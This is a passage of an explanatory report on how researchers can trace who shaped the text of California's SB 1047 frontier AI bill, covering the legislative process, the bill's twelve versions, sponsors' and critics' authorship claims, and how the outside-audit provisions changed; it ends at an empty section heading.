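# Tracing who shaped the text of frontier AI bills: amendments, letters and lobbying records

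## SB 1047, its paper trail and what it means to shape a bill's text

People who follow a bill through a legislature often disagree about who changed its text. A company may take credit for softening a clause, a campaign group may blame the company, and committee staff may remember drafting the clause themselves. These are attribution claims, which state that a particular person or organisation caused particular text to be in a bill or to be removed from it. Researchers and journalists test such claims against documents, chiefly the successive versions of the bill, the letters that interested groups sent about it, and the reports that organisations file when they pay lobbyists.

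California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is a good case for learning the methods. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it to regulate the largest AI models. It went through twelve published versions in seven months and drew organised support and opposition before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Parts of it later appeared in California and New York laws.

### What the bill would have required

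The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by further training such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal in a person; and other harms of similar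 gravity. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, and allow employees to take their concerns to the state. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

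### How words get into a California bill

Anyone can propose a law in California. According to the State Assembly's guide for the public, a person or group persuades a legislator to take up an idea, and the legislator sends it, with any suggested language, to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys draft the bill. The people who had the idea may then check that the draft includes what they wanted. The legislator who carries the bill is called its "author" regardless of who wrote the text, which causes a good deal of confusion about authorship.

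The Legislative Counsel's attorneys draft every bill and amendment. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist and law teacher, stresses in Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel* that they are nonpartisan and do not add their own ideas. However, a legislator may authorise an outsider to talk to the drafting attorney, or may ask the attorney to work from an interest group's draft. Attorneys also borrow from other states' laws and from model acts. Because they write everything in the same house style, a sentence that began in a trade association's memo can look just like one that began in a senator's office. Two bills can also share a sentence because both drafters started from the same older statute.

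Some drafting happens before a bill has an author. Lobbyists can ask a legislator's office to have the Counsel prepare an "unbacked bill", a finished text that has no number and that no legislator has promised to introduce. *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, describes how a lobbyist may carry such a text from office to office in search of an author, or keep several versions ready in case an opportunity arises late in the session. When KQED asked in 2015 how many unbacked bills the Counsel had drafted in the previous two-year session, the Counsel refused to release any records. The Counsel's request files would probably settle many disputes about who wrote what, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

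In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or formally backs the bill and works with its author, rather than a legislator as in Congress. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined the California legislature's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found a sponsor listed on 40 percent of the bills introduced and on more than 60 percent of those that became law. Sponsored bills were also more likely to pass than unsponsored bills that were similar in other measured respects.

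A sponsor may bring a legislator complete language or only an idea, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, though Kroeger treats sponsors as outsiders who write legislation and then find a legislator for it. No rule requires sponsors to be disclosed. *Interest groups often write legislation*, Rosenhall's 2013 Sacramento Bee investigation, found that committees list sponsors inconsistently and that lobbyists and lawmakers decide in private whether to reveal a group's involvement. A sponsor's name on an analysis is therefore good evidence that the group was closely involved with the bill but weak evidence that it wrote any given sentence, and a missing name is evidence of very little.

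The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from April, lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's three declared sponsors. The first is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, the second campaigns on economic policy, and the third is a youth-led group that works on AI. A press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website names the same sponsors and lists three senators as coauthors.

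After introduction, a bill goes to one or more policy committees according to its subject. Each committee's staff, known as consultants, write an analysis before the hearing and commonly work out amendments with the author's office. Author's amendments are changes the author puts forward, while committee amendments are changes the committee proposes as a condition or result of its hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, shows how closely the two can be linked. It includes the full text of the committee's amendments and records Wiener's commitments to negotiate further ones. Some amendments only correct drafting mistakes and don't reflect lobbying. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the words "in 2024" had been left in the definition of a covered model by mistake after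 an earlier round of amendments, and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

A bill that would cost the state money must also pass an Appropriations Committee, where it is harder to trace who shaped the text. Bills above a cost threshold go onto the "suspense file", where they wait until the committee decides them all in one sitting. The threshold is $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees' Actions*. At that sitting members vote without further testimony, as Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains. Before then, a lobbyist with a bill on suspense talks to the committee's staff and members, and above all to the chair, Micheli told CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organisation that covers the state government. In the summer of 2024 the two Appropriations Committees stopped about a third of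 the 830 bills on their files. Corey Jackson, an Assembly Democrat who lost a child tax credit bill that way, could not say who had stopped it. Lorena Gonzalez, who once chaired the Assembly's committee, thinks "secretive" is an unfair word for the process, because anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in. She has a point about the fiscal case for or against a bill, but the estimates do not show who asked for an amendment.

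SB 1047 went through the suspense file in both houses and was amended both times. The second time was on 15 August 2024, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee had 315 bills before it. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the chair, Buffy Wicks, covered SB 1047 in two sentences. She said it passed with "author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow a provision on public computing, then explained how the vote would be recorded. Wicks closed the hearing by announcing that the text of most amendments would be online on Monday, and people argued for four days about changes they could not yet read.

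A bill goes from committee to the floor, where the whole house votes and can amend it again. Because SB 1047 was a Senate bill that the Assembly had amended, the Senate then had to agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. If the Senate had refused, a conference committee of three members from each house would have tried to settle on a common version. The governor signs or vetoes the final bill, and the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

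### The calendar

The version dates below come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and the steps and votes come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Both sites republish official legislative data.

| Version | Date (2024) | How the text arose | Vote or decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduced | 7 February | Wiener's bill as filed | None |
| 2. Amended | 20 March | Author's amendments | Senate Judiciary, 2 April: 9–0 |
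| 3. Amended | 8 April | Senate Judiciary, "do pass as amended" | None before the next version |
| 4. Amended | 16 April | Author's amendments | Senate Governmental Organization, 23 April: 11–0 |
| 5. Amended | 30 April | Author's amendments | Senate Appropriations, 16 May: 5–0 |
| 6. Amended | 16 May | Senate Appropriations, "do pass as amended" | Senate floor, 21 May: 32–1 |
| 7. Amended | 5 June | Author's amendments | Assembly Privacy, 18 June: 8–0 |
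| 8. Amended | 20 June | Assembly Privacy, "do pass as amended" | Assembly Judiciary, 2 July: 9–1 |
| 9. Amended | 3 July | Assembly Judiciary, "do pass as amended" | Assembly Appropriations, 15 August: 11–3 |
| 10. Amended | 19 August | Assembly Appropriations, "do pass as amended" | None before the next version |
| 11. Amended | 22 August | Assembly floor amendments | Assembly floor, 28 August: 48–16; Senate concurrence, 29 August: 30–9 |
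| 12. Enrolled | 3 September | Final text for the governor | Veto, 29 September |

The third column is easy to over-read because it records the procedural route by which an amendment arrived, which may have little to do with who drafted it. Version 10 is the clearest case. In the official history, the committee passed the bill "as amended", but in the transcript Wicks, speaking from the chair, called the same changes author's amendments. A reader could therefore credit either the committee or Wiener, depending on which document they read, and neither document identifies who had asked for the changes.

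Votes are a poor guide too. California legislators seldom vote no. By CalMatters' count, 2,403 bills died in the two-year session that ended in 2024, only 25 of them by a majority of noes. Members who dislike a bill can just not vote. The roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* show seven senators absent from the 32–1 vote in May and three of the Privacy Committee's eleven members absent in June. The Senate's noes rose from one in May to nine in August, but the August vote was on a different text and came after months of public argument, so the tallies can't be used to separate the effect of the amendments from the effect of that argument.

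Governor Newsom explained his veto in the last document in the sequence, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and scale, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Who produces the evidence

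The published versions are the firmest evidence. The Legislative Counsel prepares them, they carry dates, and their wording is not in dispute. California reprints the whole bill each time it changes, and LegiScan has no separate amendments on file for SB 1047, so readers learn what an amendment did by comparing consecutive versions.

Committee and floor staff wrote twelve analyses of SB 1047 between March and October. Such analyses summarise a bill's text, name its supporters and opponents, and often explain what an amendment is for, so they are the closest thing to an official account of motive. Staff can also take sides in them. The Privacy Committee's analysis states, "To set the record straight: SB 1047's requirements are not onerous." Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, complained to CalMatters (2026) about slanted analyses in general, and thought that legislators should not have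 to rely on the opinions of a few committee staff.

Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups send the legislature letters stating their position on a bill, sometimes with detailed changes they want. A common form is the support-if-amended letter, which promises support if the bill's author makes listed changes. A dated letter of this sort records what an organisation wanted and when it said so. Hill wanted the public to see these letters. They are public records, but they sit in an online portal that only legislators and their employees can search, so outsiders have to request them bill by bill. Two Assembly bills of 2026 would have put them online. Neither had received a hearing by May, CalMatters (2026) reported, even though at least ten other state legislatures already post such letters. CalMatters had asked the Assembly for every letter it received between 1 January and 10 February,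 and got them in May, when many of the bills had died, moved on or changed heavily. A historian can work around that delay, but it is almost as bad as a refusal for someone trying to check a claim about a bill before its fate is decided.

The letters a researcher can get may also be a biased sample, because organisations choose whether to publish their own. Steve Glazer, another former senator, told CalMatters that much influencing "happens in the shadows" and usually differs from what groups put on the record.

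Hearings are of limited help in tracing who shaped a bill's text. At the Privacy Committee's June hearing, each side could bring two witnesses per bill, with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). A witness can oppose a bill in two minutes but hardly has time to propose replacement wording for a clause.

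Organisations that employ or hire lobbyists, which California law calls lobbyist employers, must file quarterly reports. These provide a separate record of spending and activity. The remaining evidence is participants' own accounts in press releases, interviews, essays and posts. These accounts often address motive directly, but participants have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. A bill's author may want to look responsive, a company may want to look constructive to regulators and powerless to its critics, and a nonprofit may want to impress its donors.

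### Attainment, authorship and influence

A claim like "the industry rewrote the bill" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Preference attainment is how closely the final text matches what an actor asked for, whatever the cause. Authorship, in the ordinary sense, is having written the words. Influence is a change in the text that would not have happened without the actor.

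Writing a bill's text, causing it to change and getting the change you asked for can be three separate things, as an invented case shows. A bill would make building owners report every lift breakdown within 24 hours. A lift manufacturer writes to the committee and asks for 72 hours. A hospital association asks for a complete exemption for hospitals and warns the chair that it will fight the bill otherwise. The chair refuses the exemption but is worried enough to tell a consultant to relax the deadline. The consultant, who has not opened the manufacturer's letter, copies 72 hours from an old law on gas leaks. The manufacturer got exactly what it asked for but had no influence. The consultant wrote the words, but the hospital association caused the change, since the deadline would have stayed at 24 hours without its warning, and it did not get the exemption it wanted. A researcher with the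 two versions of the bill and the two letters would almost certainly credit the manufacturer.

The example also shows that anyone claiming influence has to specify which part of the text was influenced. The hospitals caused the deadline to be extended, but the choice of 72 hours rather than 48 came from the consultant or the gas-leak law.

Influence can also leave the text unchanged. If a sponsor talks an author out of dropping a clause, the clause reads the same in both versions, so comparing them won't reveal the sponsor's influence. An author who expects a group to object may also write a mild clause from the start, so the group never has to send a letter.

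Attainment is by far the easiest of the three to measure, so people often use it as a proxy for influence. CalMatters has ranked California's lobbying organisations by their "success rate" on bills. The League of California Cities came 71st, with 55 percent, despite spending $2.13 million on lobbying in a year. Some government-funded lobbyists from Los Angeles County and the Bay Area did better. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, wasn't very surprised that lawmakers side with their local governments, saying, "It's where a lot of legislators are." He added that local governments also lobby hard. A legislator who already agrees with a county will vote its way whether or not it hires a lobbyist, but that vote still counts as a win in the lobbyist's success rate.

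Published claims about SB 1047 tend to conflate the three meanings. For instance, in a legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bustamante writes that Wiener substantially amended the bill in August "in response to industry advice". Readers can confirm from the bill's versions that the text changed, and can check in the letters whether the changes match what companies had requested. But "in response to" is a claim of influence, which is true only if Wiener would have left those passages unchanged had the companies said nothing.

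## Where the first draft came from

Most arguments about who shaped SB 1047 concern the amendments of August 2024, but Wiener and the people he consulted had settled much of the bill's structure before he introduced it on 7 February. The introduced bill is the first published version, so researchers can't trace the earlier drafting by comparing versions. They can instead use participants' accounts in interviews and press releases, and distinctive wording that the bill shares with older documents.

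### The 2023 intent bill

Wiener had already published an outline. On 13 September 2023 he announced SB 294, an "intent bill", which declares what the legislature intends to do but imposes no duties. Lawmakers sometimes use such a bill to collect comments before replacing it with a full text. TIME, which had interviewed Wiener the day before, reported that the bill was less than three pages long.

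Most of SB 1047's main ideas were already in the framework that Senator Scott Wiener's office described in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023). Its safety duties would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers would have to submit plans explaining which risks they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs, and they would be liable if they failed to take precautions. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

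Wiener told TIME that lawmakers had yet to choose the computing threshold or decide whether companies or individual employees should be liable, and that he could not think of an agency able to enforce the law. By February the bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations and proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

None of the three organisations that later sponsored SB 1047 appears in the SB 294 release. The only group that Wiener's office named as an adviser was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The sponsors therefore seem to have joined after the outline was public. They could still have helped shape it, since the office also referred to "a broad array of experts" without naming them.

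Accounts of where Wiener got the idea are vaguer. The New York Times traced it to "A.I. salons" that he attended in San Francisco in 2023. Scott Alexander, who quotes that report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that his former girlfriend was once asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and later heard that the senator had taken it to heart. Both stories may well be true, but neither helps explain any particular clause.

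### What the author and sponsors say

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has given the fullest account from a sponsor. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener approached the three organisations after publishing his intentions, and that they worked on "putting additional technical meat on the bones". Calvin said that some legislators leave such work to staff and outsiders, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details".

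The other two sponsors have claimed less. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the February 2024 release on SB 1047 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes both groups. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" but did not say which parts she meant. Teri Olle of Economic Security California praised CalCompute and applauded Wiener for "spearheading" the effort. Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), issued when the bill passed the Assembly in August, again stressed CalCompute. It called the group a co-sponsor but did not claim that the group had drafted any of the bill.

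Wiener described consulting a much wider circle of people. In an interview with Albergotti (2024), *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, he said his office had spent nearly a year meeting people and made "quite a few changes to the bill before we introduced it". Some of those changes responded to people who leaned towards accelerationism, the view that AI should develop with few restrictions. He said he had also talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about the bill, though he would not say whether they supported it. If his account is right, companies may have influenced the February text without any letter or amendment recording it.

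Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, gives the sponsors more credit. He writes that SB 1047 "owes much of its specifics and support" to them, and that someone apparently made a deal to combine Economic Security's wish list with that of the AI safety groups. His is the only report of such a deal, and he presents it as hearsay. He also credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute. This is doubtful, because CalCompute was in SB 294 five months before the group appeared publicly as a sponsor, and Wiener's office said then that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. The group might have suggested it privately before September 2023, but does not claim to have done so in its own statements.

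All of these people had something to gain from their version of events, and some had competing motives. A sponsor may want to impress its donors by claiming credit for the text, but it also has to avoid making its senator look like a front. A company that gave early advice may keep quiet about it so it can still oppose the bill. Opponents gain from attributing the text to a narrow interest group.

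Such a statement is weaker evidence if the speaker would have made it even if it were false. Calvin would probably have praised Wiener's grasp of detail in any case, so that remark adds little. Calvin's admission that the sponsors supplied technical content is better evidence, because it was useful to the bill's critics, who used it. Specific claims also deserve more weight than general ones. OpenAI could have contradicted Wiener if he had invented their conversations, but nobody could check whether youth input was "embedded". Even a sincere speaker may have several reasons for one decision. In August Wiener attributed his amendments both to advice from people in AI, including Anthropic, and to the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

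### The computing threshold

Participants rarely explain where individual clauses came from, so tracing those depends mostly on the wording. The computing-power threshold is the easiest to trace. SB 294 included computing power as a trigger in September 2023, but without a number. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies developing large models to report to the federal government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis confirms that SB 1047 used the same threshold as those reporting rules, and Wiener told KQED that the bill drew heavily on the order.

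Wiener also gave the committee an independent reason for the number. Developers were believed to have used only about 10^25 operations on the largest existing models, so a threshold of 10^26 would catch the next generation, and nobody could yet rule out that those models would have dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold above 10^25, but it supports 5 × 10^25 about as well as 10^26, so the executive order better explains the exact figure.

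Federal officials used the order's figure to decide who had to report, while SB 1047 used it to decide who had to adopt safeguards and certify compliance, and who could be sued by the Attorney General. The drafters also extended the definition to models with similar performance on common benchmarks. The committee's staff named no federal source for that addition and complained that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks.

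### The definition of AI

The definition changed twice in two months, and each wording appears to come from a different older text. The April analysis quotes five official definitions, so the comparison is fairly easy.

| Version of SB 1047 | Telling words | Closest match among the quoted definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "use model inference to formulate options for information or action" | US federal AI statute of 2020 |
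| 20 March | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", followed by "for explicit or implicit objectives" | European Union's AI Act |
| 8 April | "engineered or machine-based system", followed by "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Wording from the US standards agency NIST, joined to that of the OECD |

As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) uses a shortened version of the definition in the 2020 statute. The phrase about formulating options appears in none of the other four definitions. But Biden's order had cited the same statutory definition, so a drafter could have found it there while copying the threshold, and the wording would be the same either way.

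The March wording reads like the European definition without its clause about systems that adapt after deployment and its list of example outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had published a very similar definition, but put the point about autonomy in a separate sentence, so the European text is the closer match. Author's amendments made the change, and the analysis does not identify who suggested it.

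The April wording comes with a direct statement of authorship, which is rare. Committee staff wrote that the committee had come up with it "with a variety of stakeholders, including the author", by adding elements of NIST's definition to the international ones and dropping the examples. The other stakeholders remain unnamed. The California Legislature's version of 8 April contains that exact wording. Staff wanted one definition for the dozens of AI bills then before the legislature, so if the same sentence appears in another California bill, the committee's effort to harmonise them is a likelier cause than anything SB 1047's sponsors did.

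### The safety and security protocol

The February bill required developers to decide, before training a covered model, whether they could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. If they could not, they had to write a safety and security protocol that identified the tests they would run, described when they would shut the model down, and was specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it.

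Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". This was convenient for him, since a company that opposed the bill would then seem to be going back on its own promises. The bill's testing and security duties do resemble voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made at the White House in July 2023. They committed to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. But none of the commitments quoted in the analysis mentions a written protocol or the ability to shut a model down. An opposing coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 went further than "anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". The bill could have both borrowed companies' practices and gone well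 beyond them.

SB 294 is a closer predecessor of the protocol itself. Wiener's office said then that companies would have to practise "responsible scaling" and disclose plans for responding to danger signs. In the same release, Christiano argued that California should require laboratories to have "clear policies" for spotting dangerous capabilities and reacting to them. Christiano's centre was also linked to the companies through its former evaluations team, by then an independent nonprofit called METR, which had done early safety tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ideas could have passed from the companies to the bill, or from the same few researchers to both.

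The introduced text defines a "protocol" but later calls it "the policy" twice, once when describing the safeguards and once when requiring developers to revise the document every year. Both slips were still there in April. An earlier draft may have used "policy" throughout, or a drafter may have worked from a document that did. The bill elsewhere refers to the "mandatory safety policies of comparable developers", so the drafters clearly had company policies in mind. But people also mix up near-synonyms when they aren't working from a source, and the slip alone can't show which company or researcher supplied the idea.

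### Uniform pricing

The pricing rule is the provision most likely to have come from a particular sponsor. It required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Neither TIME's report on SB 294 nor Wiener's press release about it mentions anything similar. The rule appeared in February, in the first text published after the sponsors joined.

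It also fits the interests of Economic Security California Action much better than those of the other two groups. In its letter to the Judiciary Committee, Economic Security California Action argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models while owning businesses that depended on them. It said they could therefore offer favoured customers better terms, which would hurt small companies. In the passages that the committee quoted, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety wrote about dangerous capabilities and did not discuss prices.

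The letter also shares wording with Wiener's February release. Both say that the bill "requires cloud-computing companies and frontier model developers to provide" transparent pricing. This suggests that the senator's office and the sponsor shared talking points or that one copied the other. If there was direct copying, the sponsor probably copied the senator, because the release came first. But the overlap is only in descriptions of the bill, and the pricing rule itself uses different language.

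Economic Security probably put the rule in the bill, judging by the timing, the group's interests and Alexander's second-hand report of a merged wish list. But nobody involved has said who wrote the clause, which Wiener dropped in August.

### The claim that nonprofits wrote the bill

In July 2024, Brandon Gorrell made the boldest claim about who wrote SB 1047. Writing in Pirate Wires, a technology and politics outlet that had criticised the bill, he said that Wiener asked the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to co-sponsor it and that the group then wrote it "in all but name".

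Gorrell's main evidence was Calvin's May interview with another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Calvin said that Wiener had approached the sponsors for help "fleshing that out", meaning the intent bill. He also said the sponsors "provided technical advising", but Wiener and his staff "made the final call on all of the inclusions". Gorrell quoted this and wondered whether the difference was "an issue of semantics". He also pointed to a detailed thread by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defending the bill's provisions, and to Hendrycks's July testimony for the bill.

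This evidence supports a narrower claim. Calvin's words are good reason to think that the Action Fund supplied some of the technical content, and perhaps some of the text. Hendrycks's thread shows that he knew the bill well, but one would expect that of a sponsor whether or not he wrote it. Gorrell produced no draft, email or memo, and elsewhere in the same article he wrote that the group "helped craft" the bill, which fits his evidence better. The stronger claim is also harder to support because Wiener had already published the bill's main components in SB 294 when, by Calvin's account, he asked the sponsors to fill them in.

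Some supporters were equally imprecise in the other direction. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently worked at OpenAI, describes the bill as written by Wiener and then revised with nearly every faction in AI. Wiener was the bill's author in the Californian sense, meaning the legislator who introduced it, but that does not show who drafted the text.

Gorrell also noted that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement. Such grants may have made the centre's policy work possible and so indirectly influenced the bill, but Gorrell cited no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any provisions. Broader suspicion of safety groups continued after the bill. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that the White House adviser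 David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had accused some of these groups of serving themselves or billionaire backers. The groups Zeff spoke to called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

Gorrell made a more concrete allegation, that Hendrycks could profit from a market his organisation was helping to create. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI security tools and launched publicly on 16 July 2024, and SB 1047 by then required outside audits. Hendrycks replied that the bill required audits of the kind an accounting firm does, checking whether a company had done what it said, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell objected that an auditor would need test data, which Gray Swan's products might supply.

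On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Fortune (2024) later reported both the criticism and the divestment. Alexander valued the equity at about $20 million.

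Hendrycks held the stake while his organisation was sponsoring the bill, so critics had reason to raise it, but it explains little about the first draft. The February text asked developers to conduct audits "including through third parties as appropriate", which largely let them decide whether to use outsiders. In the April analysis, the calls for compulsory independent audits came from the Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit that supported the bill, and from the committee's own staff, who thought such audits might be critical.

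## Comparing the bill's versions from February to July 2024

Every change to SB 1047 after Wiener introduced it appeared in a dated public text. The legislature published nine versions between 7 February and 3 July, so researchers can see what changed between one date and the next. They can use the dates to rule out some attribution claims, because a letter sent in late July can't have caused an amendment printed in June. Finding out who wanted a change is harder and requires reading the versions alongside the committee analyses.

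### How to compare versions

The first step is to match provisions by subject, because their numbers keep changing. In California's February text, the audit duty was part of the fifth item on a list of steps to take before training, but by 3 July it had its own subdivision. When drafters added one definition on 16 April, they had to reletter the next four, and software that compares files would report all four as changes.

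California's amended bills print new words in italics and strike through old ones, which makes versions easier to compare. Plain-text copies often lose that formatting and run the old and new words together. One copy of the 5 June text refers to computers in the possession of "a person, nonderivative model developer", where the amendment had struck out "person". The markings show only what changed since the previous version, so someone who reads just the latest marked copy will miss earlier changes.

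The next step is to separate changes of substance from renaming. On 16 April, Wiener's amendments replaced "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" throughout the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Among these edits was a change that is easy to mistake for more renaming: a "shall" became a "may", so developers no longer had to assess whether a model qualified.

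People can also disagree about whether a change is substantive. Until June, the bill told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read this as a ban. Assembly staff looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and concluded that developers might only have to try their best not to release the model, so their committee replaced the wording with an explicit ban. Whether the amendment created a ban or only clarified an existing one depends on which staff read the old text correctly.

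Dating a change means finding the first version that contains it and then checking how that version came about, because the drafting may be older than the printed date. For example, the Assembly privacy committee's version came out on 20 June, but its staff had written out the amendments before the hearing on 18 June.

The last step is to look for an explanation of the changes. For a committee's amendments, the obvious place is the analysis for its hearing. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for 18 June, covers the main amendments under separate headings. Author's amendments, such as those of 16 April and 5 June, don't come out of a hearing, but the analysis before them may record a complaint or a promise from the author, and the analysis after them may describe the result.

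Researchers should check staff analyses against the text of the bill. In both April and June, staff wrote that damages and shutdown orders were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat. In the text, that limit applied only to preventive relief, such as injunctions and orders to delete a model. The California bill's 3 July version extended the limit to shutdown orders, a change that anyone relying on the analyses would have missed.

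### Six provisions in five versions

The table leaves out the versions of 20 March, 8 April, 30 April and 16 May.

| Provision | 7 February | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Same two tests, reworded | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; performance test removed | State may change the computing thresholds from 2027 | Unchanged |
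| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Developer must assess whether it can exclude them | Assessment optional; exemption renamed | "Reasonable assurance" is enough | Deleted | Still absent |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Unchanged, but state accreditation of auditors called "optional" | Unchanged | From 2028, accredited auditor's certificate needed before use or release | From 2028, independent audit every year; accreditation removed |
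| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Unchanged | Computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator; some licensed copies excluded | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuned models | Derivative, however much extra training | Unchanged | Not derivative above 25 percent of the original computing power | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Unchanged |
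| Outside guidance | Developer must implement all of it | Narrower definition of guidance | Unchanged | Developer must "consider" it | Unchanged |

In the table, audits became stricter over these five months, guidance became looser, and the exemption became easier to get and then disappeared. These changes don't fit a claim that companies steadily weakened the bill.

### Outside audits

The February bill largely left developers to decide whether to use outside auditors. The Frontier Model Division would have set up a scheme to accredit auditors, but no developer had to hire one.

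The Future of Life Institute called for compulsory audits in a letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested that Wiener either let the Division audit developers itself or require audits by independent third parties that the Division had certified. The committee's staff made almost the same suggestion, asking him to consider "authorizing or mandating government or accredited third-party auditing", and then quoted the letter.

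Wiener's amendments two weeks after the hearing did not take this up. They left the audit duty unchanged and labelled the accreditation scheme "optional", as the February text probably already implied.

Amendments made through the Assembly's privacy committee on 20 June added mandatory audits to the bill. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This requirement is close to the Institute's second remedy and could plausibly have come from it. Assembly staff called the Senate's analysis "comprehensive" and quoted several pages of it, so they had probably also read its passage on audits, including the Institute's letter.

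However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff did not credit the Institute, or anyone else, with the idea. Their list of supporters did not include the Institute, although the Senate's had, but that may only mean that it sent the Assembly committee no letter. The most distinctive part of the match, auditors approved by the Division, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accreditation scheme was in the bill before the Institute wrote. Staff who wanted a stronger bill could have decided on their own to make this voluntary scheme compulsory. The letter probably helped to put mandatory audits on the agenda, but the committee might well have decided on them without it.

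Anyone who looked only at audits would overestimate how closely legislators followed the Institute's letter. The Institute also asked Wiener to drop the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and to count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bill included neither change by 3 July.

The Institute's success also depends on the version of the bill. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments removed both the certificate and the accreditation scheme. Developers would instead hire an auditor every year from 2028, a date that the August amendments brought forward to 2026. The auditor would report on compliance and internal controls, and the Division would only issue guidance on how to audit well. The requirement for state-approved auditors had been in the bill for 13 days. The change also benefited developers, who no longer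 needed an auditor's approval before releasing a model. The text of 3 July contains no explanation of these changes.

### The limited duty exemption

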